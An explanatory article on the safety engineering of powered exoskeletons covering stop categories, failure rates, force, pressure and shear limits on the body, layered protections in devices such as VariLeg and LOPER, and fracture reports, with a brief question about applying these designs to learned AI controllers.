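# Force limits and safe stops: from powered exoskeletons to AI systems that act on people

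## What is a powered exoskeleton, and what does it mean to make one safe?

A powered exoskeleton is a wearable device whose motors apply torque, or turning force, to the wearer's joints through cuffs or straps. Most have a rigid frame along the outside of the legs or arms, with hinges roughly level with the wearer's own joints. Rehabilitation clinics use them to help patients relearn to walk or use an arm. Some people with paralysis walk in one at home, and some workers wear one for heavy lifting. Because the motors move parts of the wearer's body, a fault can injure the wearer within a fraction of a second. Manufacturers therefore build in several layers of protection. Much of this protection, and most of the vocabulary for it, comes from the safety engineering of factory machinery.

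### The parts of the device

VariLeg is a leg exoskeleton that engineers at ETH Zurich built for people with complete paralysis of the legs. It is fairly typical apart from an unusual spring mechanism in the knee. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* (Schrade, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2018) gives its specifications. An electric motor drives each hip and each knee. The motor alone can sustain only 0.56 newton metres of torque, less than it takes to open a tight jar, but it spins at up to 3,120 revolutions per minute. A 160-to-1 gear reduces the speed and increases the torque, so the joint gets up to 89.6 newton metres and turns at no more than 19.5 revolutions per minute. That torque could hold about 23 kilograms at the end of a horizontal 40-centimetre bar, and at top speed a knee would bend through a right angle in about three quarters of a second. A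 second motor in each knee tightens a spring to set how stiffly the joint resists a push. The ankle has a spring and no motor.

Cuffs hold the thigh and shank to the frame, and a brace holds the trunk. Sensors measure the joint angles, and force sensors under the heels detect contact with the ground. The frame carries the wearer's weight but does not keep the wearer upright, so the wearer uses crutches for balance. Buttons on the crutch handles start each step.

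The controller is the software that controls the motors in response to sensor readings and button presses. It has two levels. The high-level controller selects the movement. On VariLeg, it stores curves of joint angle against time for level walking, slopes and stairs, and when the wearer triggers a step, it reads a target angle for each joint from these curves. The low-level controller compares the target with the measured angle and adjusts the motor current until the two agree. The size of the adjustment depends on how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Both levels repeat their calculations 100 times a second.

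### Who wears one, and why contact is permanent

The best-studied wearers are patients, including people with spinal cord injuries and people with weakness on one side after a stroke. Zimmermann (2017), in *Existing Related Standards*, lists exoskeletons for workers and for preventing injury alongside those for patients. The division between medical and non-medical uses has legal consequences, since ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), a safety standard for personal care robots, covers physical assistance devices but excludes medical ones.

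Factories have traditionally protected people from robots by keeping the two apart. According to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, robots that do not need to interact with workers typically stand behind fences or other guards. Newer "collaborative" robots work alongside people, who can still step back. The wearer of an exoskeleton cannot step away from the machine, which loads and unloads the same patches of skin and the same joints with every step.

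An exoskeleton stays in contact with its wearer, which creates hazards that don't arise when a fence keeps people away from a robot. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, point out that illness or injury can change how a patient perceives pain, so a wearer may not notice that a cuff is injuring them. They also note that the axis of a human knee shifts as the knee bends, while the hinge of an exoskeleton usually stays fixed, so the two become misaligned during each step and the cuffs pull on the leg. Adjusting the straps cannot remove this mismatch, so some unwanted force is present even when every part works as intended. Patients may also use a wearable device at home or in the park, where nobody controls the surroundings as they would in a factory.

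### Hazard, risk, safety function and safe state

The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. An exoskeleton's knee motor is a hazard whenever someone is wearing the device. The risk depends on how likely the motor is to force the knee past its natural range and how bad the injury would be.

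Zimmermann summarises the fixed order in which designers reduce risk. They first try to make the design itself harmless, for instance with a weaker motor or a metal end stop that blocks the hinge. Where that is impossible, they add safeguards and, after those, warnings and instructions. If none of this is enough, nobody should use the machine.

Many safeguards depend on the machine's own electronics. Engineers call such a safeguard a safety function, meaning a part of the machine whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. *Safe drive controls with frequency converters* (Apfeld, Zilligen and Köhler, 2014) divides a safety function into a sensor, some logic and an output. In a torque cut-off for a knee, the sensor would measure the torque, the logic would compare it with a limit, and the output would switch off the motor. Engineers need strict proof that these parts are reliable,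 but not the rest of the control system, which operates the machine and is usually much larger, so the division saves a great deal of work.

When a safety function acts, it should bring the machine to a safe state, one in which the machine can remain without endangering anyone. For most machines that state is "power off", as Apfeld and colleagues assume in their example circuits. They make an exception for machines that hold up a load, since the load may fall when the motor loses power. A paralysed person standing in an exoskeleton may fall for the same reason.

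### Three ways to stop

Machine builders distinguish three categories of stop by what happens to the power.

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once. Nothing brakes the motor, which coasts until friction or the load brings it to rest.
- **Category 1** uses the motor to brake and cuts the power once the machine stands still.
- **Category 2** brakes in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards, so that the motors can hold their position. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, adds that the robot stays on its planned path while it slows down.

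Apfeld and colleagues give an example of each stop category. A motor may coast to a halt (Category 0) when someone opens a guard door, provided it stops before anyone can reach it. An unbalanced sugar centrifuge needs Category 1 because its drum weighs tonnes and could break loose if left to spin. A machine tool may need Category 2 so that an operator can measure a workpiece without losing the exact position.

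The simplest Category 1 stop brakes the motor under power and uses a timer to cut the power after a set delay, without checking that the motor is slowing down. Apfeld and colleagues warn that a defective drive could even accelerate until the timer runs out. A better version monitors the deceleration and cuts the power as soon as the motor is not slowing as planned.

An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers, and it should work whatever state the controller is in. On machinery, it is a Category 0 or 1 stop, both of which end with the power off. Cutting the power may not suit someone who is standing up in an exoskeleton.

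### Faults, design errors and failure rates

Safety functions can also fail, in two ways. One is random hardware failure, in which a sound part wears out or breaks, as when a solder joint cracks on an angle sensor. Engineers can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they know the average rate from experience with similar parts. A second sensor gives good protection because both are unlikely to fail at the same moment.

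A systematic failure comes from an error that was in the product or its instructions before anything broke. If a programmer enters the knee's limit with the wrong sign, every exoskeleton of that model has the same error, and a second computer running the same program will repeat it. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, note that only a change to the design, manufacturing, operating methods or documentation removes such failures, and that software accounts for a large share of them. Duplication can also fail for physical reasons. In one of their examples, two controllers run side by side as a precaution, and a surge in the power supply disables both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or design error defeats several layers at once.

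For random failures, engineers state the required reliability as a number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when needed, so a fault that only stops the machine unnecessarily does not count. One family of standards uses performance levels from a to e to rate reliability, and another uses safety integrity levels (SIL). Hauke and colleagues show how the two scales correspond, using the 2015 edition of the performance-level standard. A draft from ISO (2026) already refers to that edition's 2023 successor.

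| Performance level | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per hour | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Corresponding SIL | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Level d allows one dangerous failure in between one and ten million hours. For a thousand exoskeletons, each used for a thousand hours a year, that is at most about one failure a year. No clinical trial could confirm a rate that low. VariLeg's two test users each trained for an hour three times a week over four months, roughly a hundred hours in total, without any adverse event. A machine ten thousand times less reliable than level d would probably also have completed those hours without one.

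Engineers therefore calculate the rate by adding the rates of the sensor, the logic and the output. With invented but plausible values of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a sensor, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the logic and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the switch that cuts off one motor, the sum is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is level d. If the function has to cut off four motors to protect the wearer, the sum rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the result drops to level c. In a factory, the designer can often leave out motors that are too far away to hurt the operator. This is harder to do with an exoskeleton because the wearer is fastened to all of them.

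The required level depends on the risk. In the method that Hauke and colleagues explain, the designer asks whether the injury would be irreversible, whether the person is exposed often or for long, and whether the person could get out of the way. Their worked example is a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator's hands are under the blade all day and the blade falls too fast to dodge, so the machine needs level e. Other rules govern medical exoskeletons, but the same questions are useful for them. The wearer is exposed for the whole operating time and can hardly get away, so the level depends only on how severe the injury could be. The method gives level c if the worst outcome is a bruise and level e if it is lasting damage to a joint.

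None of these numbers covers design errors, so a safety function with an excellent calculated failure rate can still do the wrong thing every time if someone specified it wrongly. The standards prescribe careful specification, review, testing and, where possible, a second channel of a different design to guard against such errors. They also include a checklist of countermeasures against common-cause failures, on which a duplicated system must score at least 65 points out of 100.

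### A programmed gait and a learned controller

The VariLeg exoskeleton walks by replaying a programmed gait, which its engineers made by modifying reference data on how unimpaired people walk. Before anyone puts the device on, the engineers can print out the target knee angle for every hundredth of a second and check the largest value against a human knee's range of motion.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, not from written instructions for how the knee should move. It is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula that turns sensor readings into motor commands using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly tries the formula on recorded or simulated walking, scores the result (for staying upright, say, or for reducing the wearer's effort) and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score.

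If the wearer's foot catches on the edge of a carpet during a programmed gait, the target angle keeps advancing while the real knee lags behind, and the low-level controller pushes harder to close the gap. This may well trip the wearer, but an engineer can calculate beforehand how hard the motor will push. A learned controller whose training included stumbles might instead lift the foot clear and prevent the fall. If the training contained nothing similar, the network still produces a command, which may be harmless or may be a hard kick in the wrong direction, and the engineer has to run the network on those particular readings to find out. A bad response is a systematic failure, present in every copy of the network, and engineers can't look up its rate in a table of component data.

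A well-protected exoskeleton is designed to keep people safe even when its controller is wrong. Hard limits bound the torque, speed or position, and the controller cannot change them. The emergency stop works whatever the controller does. The wearer, or an attendant standing by, can override the controller while the machine is running. A safety layer, which is a simple, non-learned component, can check the controller's commands and limit or replace them. These measures must be independent, so that whatever makes one fail does not also make another fail. Engineers developed them for machines whose normal behaviour somebody had written down. Learned controllers now also drive general-purpose robots and are starting to be used to control infrastructure, where a wrong command can hurt people who never put on a device. Can the same layered design protect people from AI that acts on them?

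## How much force may a machine put on a human body?

A hard limit on torque protects a wearer only if it is set at the right value. To choose that value, designers look at how much a body can take before it hurts, the skin breaks, a joint bends too far or a bone cracks. Researchers have measured pain far more thoroughly than bone strength, yet fractures are the most common injury in US reports about exoskeletons.

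### Pain as a limit

The most detailed limits come from factories. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, lists a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. Bessler and colleagues explain that these values are based on experiments that measured when pressure starts to hurt healthy adults. The limits apply to accidental contact, such as a collision or a hand caught against a table.

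Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, made similar measurements on 40 healthy men in their twenties. An experimenter turned a hand wheel to press a probe slowly against 29 points on each man's body. The man indicated when the pressure became painful and again when he could bear no more. The table shows some of the force results (ten newtons are roughly the weight of one kilogram). Each measured value is the force by which three quarters of the men had begun to feel pain or had reached the most they could bear.

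| Site | Pain begins (N) | Pain becomes unbearable (N) | ISO/TS 15066 limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 36 | 110 | 65 |
| Thigh muscle | 87 | 261 | 220 |
| Kneecap | 136 | 323 | 220 |
| Middle of the shin | 94 | 384 | 130 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 96 | 460 | 140 |

At 28 of the 29 sites, pain began below the ISO force limit. A robot that pressed on the shin with the permitted 130 newtons would have hurt more than three quarters of these men. Han and colleagues still consider the ISO limits too strict, because robots must work slowly to meet them, and propose limits based on the most pain a person can bear. They note that at that level only a few men had redness or bruising and none needed treatment.

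That proposal may suit a healthy worker who bumps into a robot once, but it is a poor guide for patients, because the trial excluded anyone with abnormal sensation and many exoskeleton wearers feel little or nothing in their legs. Thresholds also varied widely, even though the participants were very similar. At the most sensitive site, pain began at 24 newtons on average with a standard deviation of 17, so a force that one man barely noticed hurt another.

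### From a force limit to a speed limit

In a collision, the force on the body depends on how fast the machine is moving. ISO/TS 15066 treats the struck part of the body as a spring and converts a force limit into a speed limit:

v = F / √(μk)

- **v** is the highest permitted speed, in metres per second, at which the machine and the body may approach each other.
- **F** is the permitted force in newtons.
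- **k** is the stiffness of the body region in newtons per metre.
- **μ** is the reduced mass in kilograms, which combines the moving mass of the machine, m₁, with the mass of the body part, m₂: μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂). It is always smaller than either mass.

The formula follows from conservation of energy. The two colliding parts bring an energy of ½μv² to the impact, and the model assumes that all of it goes into compressing the tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the speed limit.

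Suppose the lower leg of an exoskeleton swings forward and hits the shin of a therapist standing too close. The ISO limit for the shin is 130 newtons. Assume the moving leg has a mass of 5 kilograms, the therapist weighs 75 kilograms and the shin has a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass is 5 × 75 / 80, or about 4.7 kilograms. The square root of 4.7 × 60,000 is about 530, so the speed limit is 130 / 530, or about 0.25 metres per second.

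At its top speed, the VariLeg knee would move the end of a 40-centimetre shank at about 0.8 metres per second, more than three times this limit. The model predicts a collision force of around 430 newtons at that speed. The 130-newton limit is for slow clamping, and a designer might reasonably allow more in a brief knock, but doubling the permitted force would only raise the speed limit to 0.5 metres per second. Slowing the leg down helps more than making it lighter, because halving the speed halves the force, while halving the moving mass reduces it by less than 30 per cent.

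The calculation leaves out a motor that keeps pushing after the impact and a wall that stops the therapist from moving away, and either could make the injury worse. It is also of little use for estimating the force on the wearer, whose leg moves at almost the same speed as the machine. That force depends mainly on the motor's torque and the cuff's position.

### Pressure and rubbing under a cuff

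Suppose a knee motor applies 20 newton metres of torque and the cuff presses on the lower leg 0.3 metres below the joint. The force on the leg is 20 / 0.3, or about 67 newtons. If the cuff spreads this force evenly over 100 square centimetres, the pressure is about 6.7 kilopascals (a kilopascal is 1,000 newtons per square metre).

According to reviews that Bessler and colleagues cite, pressure around a whole limb begins to hurt healthy people at 16 to 34 kilopascals. For patients with chronic pain, the pain begins at about 10 to 18 kilopascals and becomes unbearable before the pressure reaches 25.

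But a cuff never presses evenly, and the pressure peaks along its edges and wherever bone lies close under the skin. If the cuff tilts slightly, half of the force might pass through a strip along the edge 10 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide. The pressure on that strip would be 33 kilopascals, five times the average. This is enough to hurt most healthy people and more than many patients with chronic pain could stand, although the comparison is rough because the thresholds are for pressure all around the limb. A sensor that measured only the total force would still read 67 newtons, and the average would still be 6.7 kilopascals.

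Tight straps add their own pressure, and the motor may be much stronger than the one in this example. VariLeg's full torque of 89.6 newton metres, acting through the same cuff, would produce an average pressure of 30 kilopascals, and any peaks would be higher.

Massardi, Rodriguez-Cianca and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and Evaluation of Human–Exoskeleton Interaction Dynamics*, reviewed 54 studies that measured the forces between exoskeletons and people. They argue that judging whether a contact is safe requires knowing its area as well as its force. Of the 22 studies that set out to evaluate or improve safety, only ten compared their measurements with any safety reference. Those references mostly came from tests that press on a single point, which are unsuitable for a load that surrounds a limb. ISO/TS 15066 allows 2,200 kilopascals on a small spot in the middle of the shin, dozens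 of times the pressure at which a tight cuff starts to hurt.

How much pressure a person can tolerate also depends on how long it lasts. Bessler and colleagues report that steady pressure at half the pain threshold becomes painful after a few minutes. Even recent tests of inflatable cuffs on walking people lasted only 60 seconds each, far less than a normal exoskeleton session.

Some devices, particularly exosuits (soft exoskeletons made largely of fabric), pull along the limb instead of pressing against it. In *Characterizing the comfort limits of forces*, Yandell, Ziemnicki and colleagues (2020) measured how strong a pull ten healthy young adults would accept. A motor tugged downwards on a shoulder harness or on a sleeve around the thigh or shank, and each tug was 50 newtons stronger than the one before. Participants pressed an off-switch when they did not want a stronger pull. On average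 they stopped at 621 newtons on the shoulders, 867 on the thigh and 702 on the shank, which is roughly their body weight.

Individual limits varied widely around these averages, from about 250 newtons to nearly 1,200. The experiment could not go above 1,200 newtons, so a few people's true limits may have been higher. Between the first and the fourth day, the average limits rose by 20 to 35 per cent as participants got used to the pull. The limits therefore depend on experience as well as on the body, and they aren't evidence that the tissue is safe. On the third day, three of the ten participants reported discomfort in the shank, and the researchers stopped testing that part of their leg.

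A cuff also drags along the skin, which creates a sideways load called shear. If the cuff grips well, the surface of the skin stays with it while deeper layers move. The layers can then separate, and the gap fills with fluid to form a blister. Where the skin is thin, the surface is more likely to rub off. Shear also makes pressure more dangerous. Massardi and colleagues cite experiments in which strong shear halved the pressing force needed to close a blood vessel.

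The published limit for shear depends on how long the rubbing lasts. Bessler and colleagues give it as about 40 to 45 kilopascals for 3 minutes and about 25 to 30 kilopascals for 23 minutes. An ISO technical report on testing personal care robots has adopted this limit. The limit comes from earlier experiments on friction blisters in volunteers and from tests that rubbed a steel plate against pig skin. Researchers then checked it with a real cuff on a robot arm.

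Pig skin resembles human skin but is considerably thicker, so the two may not fail at the same load. The check with the cuff measured the total sideways force, which again hides any local peak. The curve also does not extend to the length of many sessions. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, Gagnon, Escalona and colleagues (2018) trained people with paralysed legs, who walked for 33 minutes per session on average. None had skin problems, but the researchers note that such problems affected up to half of the participants in earlier studies. Bessler and colleagues recommend clearly lower limits for patients because the existing curve marks where blisters form, and a blister can lead to serious complications in someone whose skin heals badly.

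### Limits at the joint

A joint has a natural range, and forcing it further can tear a ligament. Clinicians know the normal ranges well, so a designer can easily find a limit. To test it, an engineer attaches a dummy load, runs the machine's joint back and forth at full speed and measures the angle throughout.

But many patients have less than the normal range of motion. Of 30 people Gagnon and colleagues examined for their trial, 13 could not bend their ankles far enough. An end stop at the normal limit would not protect such a person, so Bessler and colleagues recommend an additional, adjustable limit that a therapist can set for each patient. The therapist also needs to know the patient's history. One participant in Gagnon's trial had not told the researchers about a completely torn knee ligament. In the tenth session, the knee bent severely backwards, and from then on the researchers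 blocked it 3 degrees short of straight.

Torque limits need a different test. COVR, an EU-funded project on robot safety, describes one for rehabilitation devices that act on one joint in *Test Torque Limitation for a Restraint Type Robotic Device* (2021). A rigid rod replaces the patient's limb to represent the worst case, because straps and soft tissue would absorb some of the torque.

To check how much torque the device can apply, the engineer ties the rod to the floor with a rope that doesn't stretch and puts a force sensor in the rope. The device pulls the rope taut and then raises its torque steadily. Multiplying the measured force by the distance between the rope and the joint axis gives the actual torque. With a limit of 20 newton metres and a rope attached 0.3 metres from the axis, the sensor should never show more than 67 newtons. The engineer repeats the test at least twice at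 each of three or more settings. The device fails the test if it exceeds the set torque, or if it lets go so suddenly that the movement could injure someone.

A second test covers the opposite case, in which the patient pushes against a device that is supposed to hold still. The engineer hangs weights from the rod over a pulley until the torque reaches the manufacturer's specified maximum. The device must hold its position, because a motor that suddenly gives way could jerk the joint. Under the procedure, the engineer must also repeat the tests with relevant faults present, because the limit needs to work even when the device is faulty.

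A pass shows that the machine stays within its set limit, but there is only modest evidence for deciding which limit suits a patient. The COVR procedure includes reference values for the ankle. Researchers obtained them by manually stretching the ankles of children with and without cerebral palsy and recording the torque the children tolerated. For other joints, Bessler and colleagues suggest starting from the torques that healthy people can produce with their own muscles or that therapists apply during training, but they warn that patients may tolerate less.

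### When the joints do not line up

Limiting the motor's torque does not fully limit the load on the knee, because a misaligned hinge also pulls the leg in directions the motor does not act in. Part of this load passes through the rigid frame, so a sensor on the motor may not detect it.

Bessler-Etten, Schaake and colleagues (2022) built an artificial leg for *Assessing effects of exoskeleton misalignment on knee joint load during swing*, because no one can put a force sensor into a patient's knee for a safety test. The leg consists of two hinged aluminium tubes surrounded by foam, with a sensor just above the hinge that measures force and torque in all directions. The researchers fastened an ordinary knee brace to the leg, shifted or rotated the brace by various amounts, and bent the leg by pulling on a rope. Misalignment raised some of the forces and torques in the knee to several times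 their values with the brace well aligned. Both twisting the brace around the leg and sliding it up, down, forwards or backwards affected the load.

The leg hung freely during these tests, so they don't show what happens in a knee that carries body weight. Jiang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Study on the Influence of Rotation Axis Misalignment*, simulated the whole step on a computer, based on recordings of 16 volunteers. When the exoskeleton's axis was 5 centimetres behind the wearer's, the peak torque that bends the knee rose by 211 per cent, to about three times its normal value. At 2 centimetres behind, it rose by as much as 55 per cent. When the axis was 2 centimetres too far forward, the exoskeleton slightly hindered the knee instead of assisting it.

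Jiang and colleagues advise keeping the misalignment within 2 centimetres. This may be hard in practice, because Massardi and colleagues report that misalignments can reach about 10 centimetres during movement even if the joints line up at the start. A torque limit verified on a rigid rod could therefore permit a much higher load in a real knee, depending on how carefully someone fitted the device.

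### Fractures within the limits

Injury records show how well these limits work in practice. TPLC, the US Food and Drug Administration's medical device database, contains 17 reports about powered leg exoskeletons for 2021 to 2025: two each in 2021 and 2022, one in 2023, and six each in 2024 and 2025.

Fractures are the most commonly reported injury. Six reports are coded as a bone fracture, two as a limb fracture and one as a hip fracture, although a single report can have more than one code. Bruises and abrasions, which most of the research on cuffs aims to prevent, appear once each. Manufacturers and hospitals are probably less likely to report minor skin injuries, so the low counts do not mean these injuries are rare.

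Seven of the 17 reports are coded as adverse events in which nobody identified a problem with the device or its use. We would expect such reports if some exoskeletons injured people while working as designed, but they are weak evidence of this because investigators may have missed a fault, and four other reports contain too little information to classify. The database also counts device problems and injuries separately, so its counts don't show how many of the seven involved a fracture.

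The counts do not give an injury rate either, because the database does not record how many people used an exoskeleton or for how long. The rise after 2023 may partly reflect wider use. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, agreed in January 2024 to pay for one model, the ReWalk.

There is good medical reason to expect fractures when an exoskeleton makes people with spinal cord injuries stand and walk, because bone weakens when it no longer carries weight. De Carvalho, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *Hip, knee, and ankle joint forces during exoskeletal-assisted walking*, cite studies in which people lost up to 73 per cent of the bone below a spinal cord injury within a few years.

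De Carvalho and colleagues estimated the forces on the joints by recording one able-bodied man walking in a ReWalk exoskeleton and simulating the forces inside his legs. The peak force in his knee was between 2.8 and 5.8 times his body weight, depending on how they modelled the contact between man and machine, compared with 3.1 to 3.5 times in ordinary walking. Forces at the ankle were lower in the exoskeleton than in ordinary walking. The simulation left out the crutches, which carry some of the weight, and included the pull of working muscles, which a paralysed person lacks, so the figures for patients could be quite different. Still, the results suggest that walking in an exoskeleton can load a joint about as heavily as normal walking, and a very fragile skeleton may not withstand that load.

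One of the 14 people who began training in the study by Gagnon and colleagues broke both heel bones after two introductory sessions and one training session. The researchers' screening had excluded people with a recent leg fracture and required every participant to stand for at least half an hour. They could not establish the cause, but suspect a combination of fragile bone and the impact of the heel on the floor. They cite a measured impact of about 36 per cent of body weight, which is less than the load of standing on one leg.

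If that explanation is right, no limit on motor torque would have prevented the injury, because the load came mostly from the wearer's own weight. The exercise is meant to put that weight on the legs.

### How often do bones break?

Estimates of the fracture rate in trials vary widely. Gagnon and colleagues cite a review that put it at 3.4 per cent of participants, while De Carvalho and colleagues mention rates of up to 10 per cent. Small trials cannot give a precise rate. One case among 14 people, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 34 per cent.

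Combining the trials is of limited help. Tamburella, Lorusso and colleagues (2022), in *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health conditions*, found 41 studies of exoskeletons for people with spinal cord injury, with 566 participants in total. Only one of the studies was randomised. The others averaged about 10 out of 28 for quality. They also enrolled people whom researchers had already judged fit enough to take part.

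The largest figures come from Lifeward (2026), which makes the ReWalk and has an interest in the result. In May, it reported that 3 per cent of all devices prescribed since 2013 were associated with a leg fracture. For 2020 to 2025 the figure was 0.3 per cent, and the company reported no fractures among 97 users in Germany since 2018. It credits better technology and training. In October, Lifeward publicised an independent study in which people used the device for a median of 33 months without a reported fall or a fracture related to the exoskeleton.

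The overall figure of 3 per cent is close to the review's 3.4 per cent, which makes it more credible. The decline is harder to interpret because Lifeward counted fractures per device, and a device received in 2025 has had little time to cause one. Use also varied widely, from hundreds of steps a year to hundreds of thousands, so a rate per step or per hour would be more informative. The German result is encouraging, particularly because the group included people with osteoporosis, but the group had only 97 people. If 3 per cent of such users broke a bone, a group that size would still have no fractures about one time in twenty.

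Lifeward names patient selection as another likely reason for the improvement. If so, part of the improvement came from deciding who should wear the machine, which a built-in limit cannot do. Gagnon and colleagues call for guidelines on assessing fracture risk before training starts, possibly with a minimum bone density at the ankle and foot.

A force that is harmless to one exoskeleton wearer can break another's bone. The device can measure its own torque many times a second, but it has no sensor for bone density or an old ligament injury. If every limit were low enough to protect the frailest wearer, the motors would be too weak to lift most people out of a chair. A clinician therefore has to set the limits for each wearer before the first step and revise them as that person's body changes.

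## How do an exoskeleton's layers of protection work together?

Even a well-chosen limit is useless if the part that enforces it breaks, so designers enforce important limits in several different ways. For example, LOPER, a research robot that pushes on a walking person's leg, limits the angle of its arm with three successive thresholds. The VariLeg research exoskeleton combines software limits with separate electronics and metal end stops.

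### LOPER's staggered thresholds

Engineers at the University of Twente built LOPER to measure how stiffly the hip and knee resist a push during walking. Van der Kooij, Fricke and colleagues describe it in *Identification of Hip and Knee Joint Impedance During the Swing Phase* (2021). LOPER is not strictly an exoskeleton, because its motor stands on the frame of a treadmill, but it holds the leg like one. The motor swings a 45-centimetre rod, and a second rod connects it to a brace just above the walker's knee. In the main experiment, LOPER pushed the thigh forward with 40 newtons for a tenth of a second at a time.

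The first layer is a limiter, software that restricts the motor's speed, acceleration and position. As the rod approaches 1.22 radians (about 70 degrees) from its neutral position, the limiter slows it down at a steady rate. Beyond that angle, the limiter only lets the rod move back towards neutral. The motor stays on, so the person can keep walking.

A second check compares the sensor readings with slightly wider limits and switches off the motor if the rod reaches 1.31 radians. The motor drive, which feeds current to the motor, cuts out at its own threshold of 1.34 radians. These automatic layers are backed up by two emergency buttons, within reach of the walker and the experimenter, and a harness that prevents falls.

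| Quantity | Limiter intervenes | Sensor check switches off motor | Drive switches off motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 1.22 rad (70°) | 1.31 rad (75°) | 1.34 rad (77°) |
| Speed | 4.71 rad/s | 6.28 rad/s | – |
| Acceleration | 500 rad/s² | – | – |
| Torque | – | 120 Nm | – |

The gap between the first two columns prevents unnecessary stops. Van der Kooij and colleagues note that if the motor switched off at the angle where the limiter intervenes, it would switch off every time the rod went slightly too far. At the limiter's top speed, the rod takes about 19 milliseconds to travel from the first threshold to the second. LOPER's main computer runs its program 1,000 times a second, so it has about 19 chances to correct an overshoot before the motor switches off. The rod reaches the drive's threshold some 6 milliseconds later, before a person could press a button.

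Staggering the thresholds shortens the normal working range, because the range has to end before the outermost threshold, which must still be safe for the leg. On LOPER, the range is 7 degrees shorter. But engineers also learn something from each stop. If the drive has to switch off a motor that is still running, both earlier layers have failed, and someone should find out why before the next session.

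The table also shows that only the angle has all three layers. Torque has a single automatic cut-off, at 120 newton metres. This is equivalent to about 270 newtons at the end of the 45-centimetre rod, nearly seven times the push used in the experiment. It also exceeds the 220 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the thigh, although that limit is for accidental contact and a brace spreads the force. A faulty controller could therefore push much harder than intended without triggering any automatic layer, as long as the leg did not move too far or too fast. For a machine like this, counting the layers that guard against each hazard is more useful than counting the layers overall.

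### VariLeg's software, electronics and end stops

Before designing VariLeg's protection, Schrade and colleagues listed what could go wrong from the point of view of the wearer, the supporting staff and the engineers. They rated each failure by how severe it would be, how often it might occur and how easy it would be to detect. The list included more than 80 potential failures, and the team ran over 100 tests to check the countermeasures.

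The software layer limits the torque and speed of the joints and rejects angles that would overstretch them. It also compares duplicate sensors, monitors the battery voltage and checks that the joints move as commanded. These functions are all in the low-level controller, which runs on three small computers. The high-level controller, which selects the movements, runs on a separate computer.

This division lets the engineers change the high-level controller freely. If someone programs a new way of climbing stairs and enters a knee angle with the wrong sign, which would bend the knee backwards, the low-level controller detects that the angle is outside the permitted range and stops the exoskeleton. The engineers therefore do not have to prove that every new movement is free of such mistakes. Filters for learned controllers rely on the same separation.

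However, the small computers that enforce the limits also control the motors, so an error in their program could both produce a bad command and disable the check that should catch it. The electronic layer can still stop the motors if this happens. The motors and the computers have separate batteries, and either of two emergency buttons on the back of the exoskeleton cuts power to the motors alone. The computers keep recording, which helps the engineers find the cause. The exoskeleton collapses without motor power, so the staff have to lower it and the wearer to the ground.

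The last technical layer is metal end stops. The team tested them at twice the motors' nominal torque, which would be about 179 newton metres at the joint. That margin is smaller than it sounds, because an electric motor can briefly exceed its continuous rating and a swinging leg also has momentum. The software should normally intervene before the joint reaches the metal. It checks the angle 100 times a second. At top speed the joint moves about 1.2 degrees between checks, so the software limit has to be at least that far inside the end stop.

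End stops only protect against excessive angles. If a motor pushes too hard while the knee is within its normal range, the wearer depends on the software limits and on someone pressing a button. None of the technical layers keeps the wearer balanced, so Schrade and colleagues also counted the trained staff as a layer. The staff had written procedures for every incident on the list and practised cutting the power and lowering an unimpaired person to the ground. During 95 training sessions with the two paralysed users, they prevented three falls.

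### Stopping a motor without the software

The simplest way to stop an exoskeleton without relying on its controller is to break the circuit that powers the motors. In *Levio*, Kyriazis, Refai and van der Kooij (2026) describe a motorised back exoskeleton for lifting that does this with a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. Pressing the emergency button cuts the current to the electromagnet, so the contactor opens and the motors lose power.

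Because the magnet needs current to keep the switch closed, a broken wire in the magnet's circuit also stops the machine. If pressing the button instead sent a current to open the switch, a broken wire would disable the button without warning the user. Levio's software also commands zero torque when a sensor fails persistently, but that command depends on a working computer, whereas the contactor does not. However, the contactor also disconnects the computer, so unlike VariLeg, Levio cannot keep recording after an emergency stop.

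An emergency stop button works only if someone presses it. The exoskeleton in *Stepping Forward with Exoskeletons* (2017) has a wireless and a wired emergency stop, plus watchdog timers that monitor communication with the motor controllers. A watchdog timer is a countdown that restarts whenever a message arrives. If the messages stop, for example because a cable has come loose or a program has frozen, the countdown runs out and the watchdog can disable the motor.

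Many industrial motor drives have a built-in function called safe torque off, which removes the torque without disconnecting the power supply. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, explains how it works in a guide to safe drives. An alternating-current motor turns because its windings produce a rotating magnetic field. Six transistors in the drive create this field by switching the current on and off in a complicated pattern. Three connect the windings to the positive side of the supply and three to the negative side. A processor generates the pattern and sends it to the transistors as a stream of pulses.

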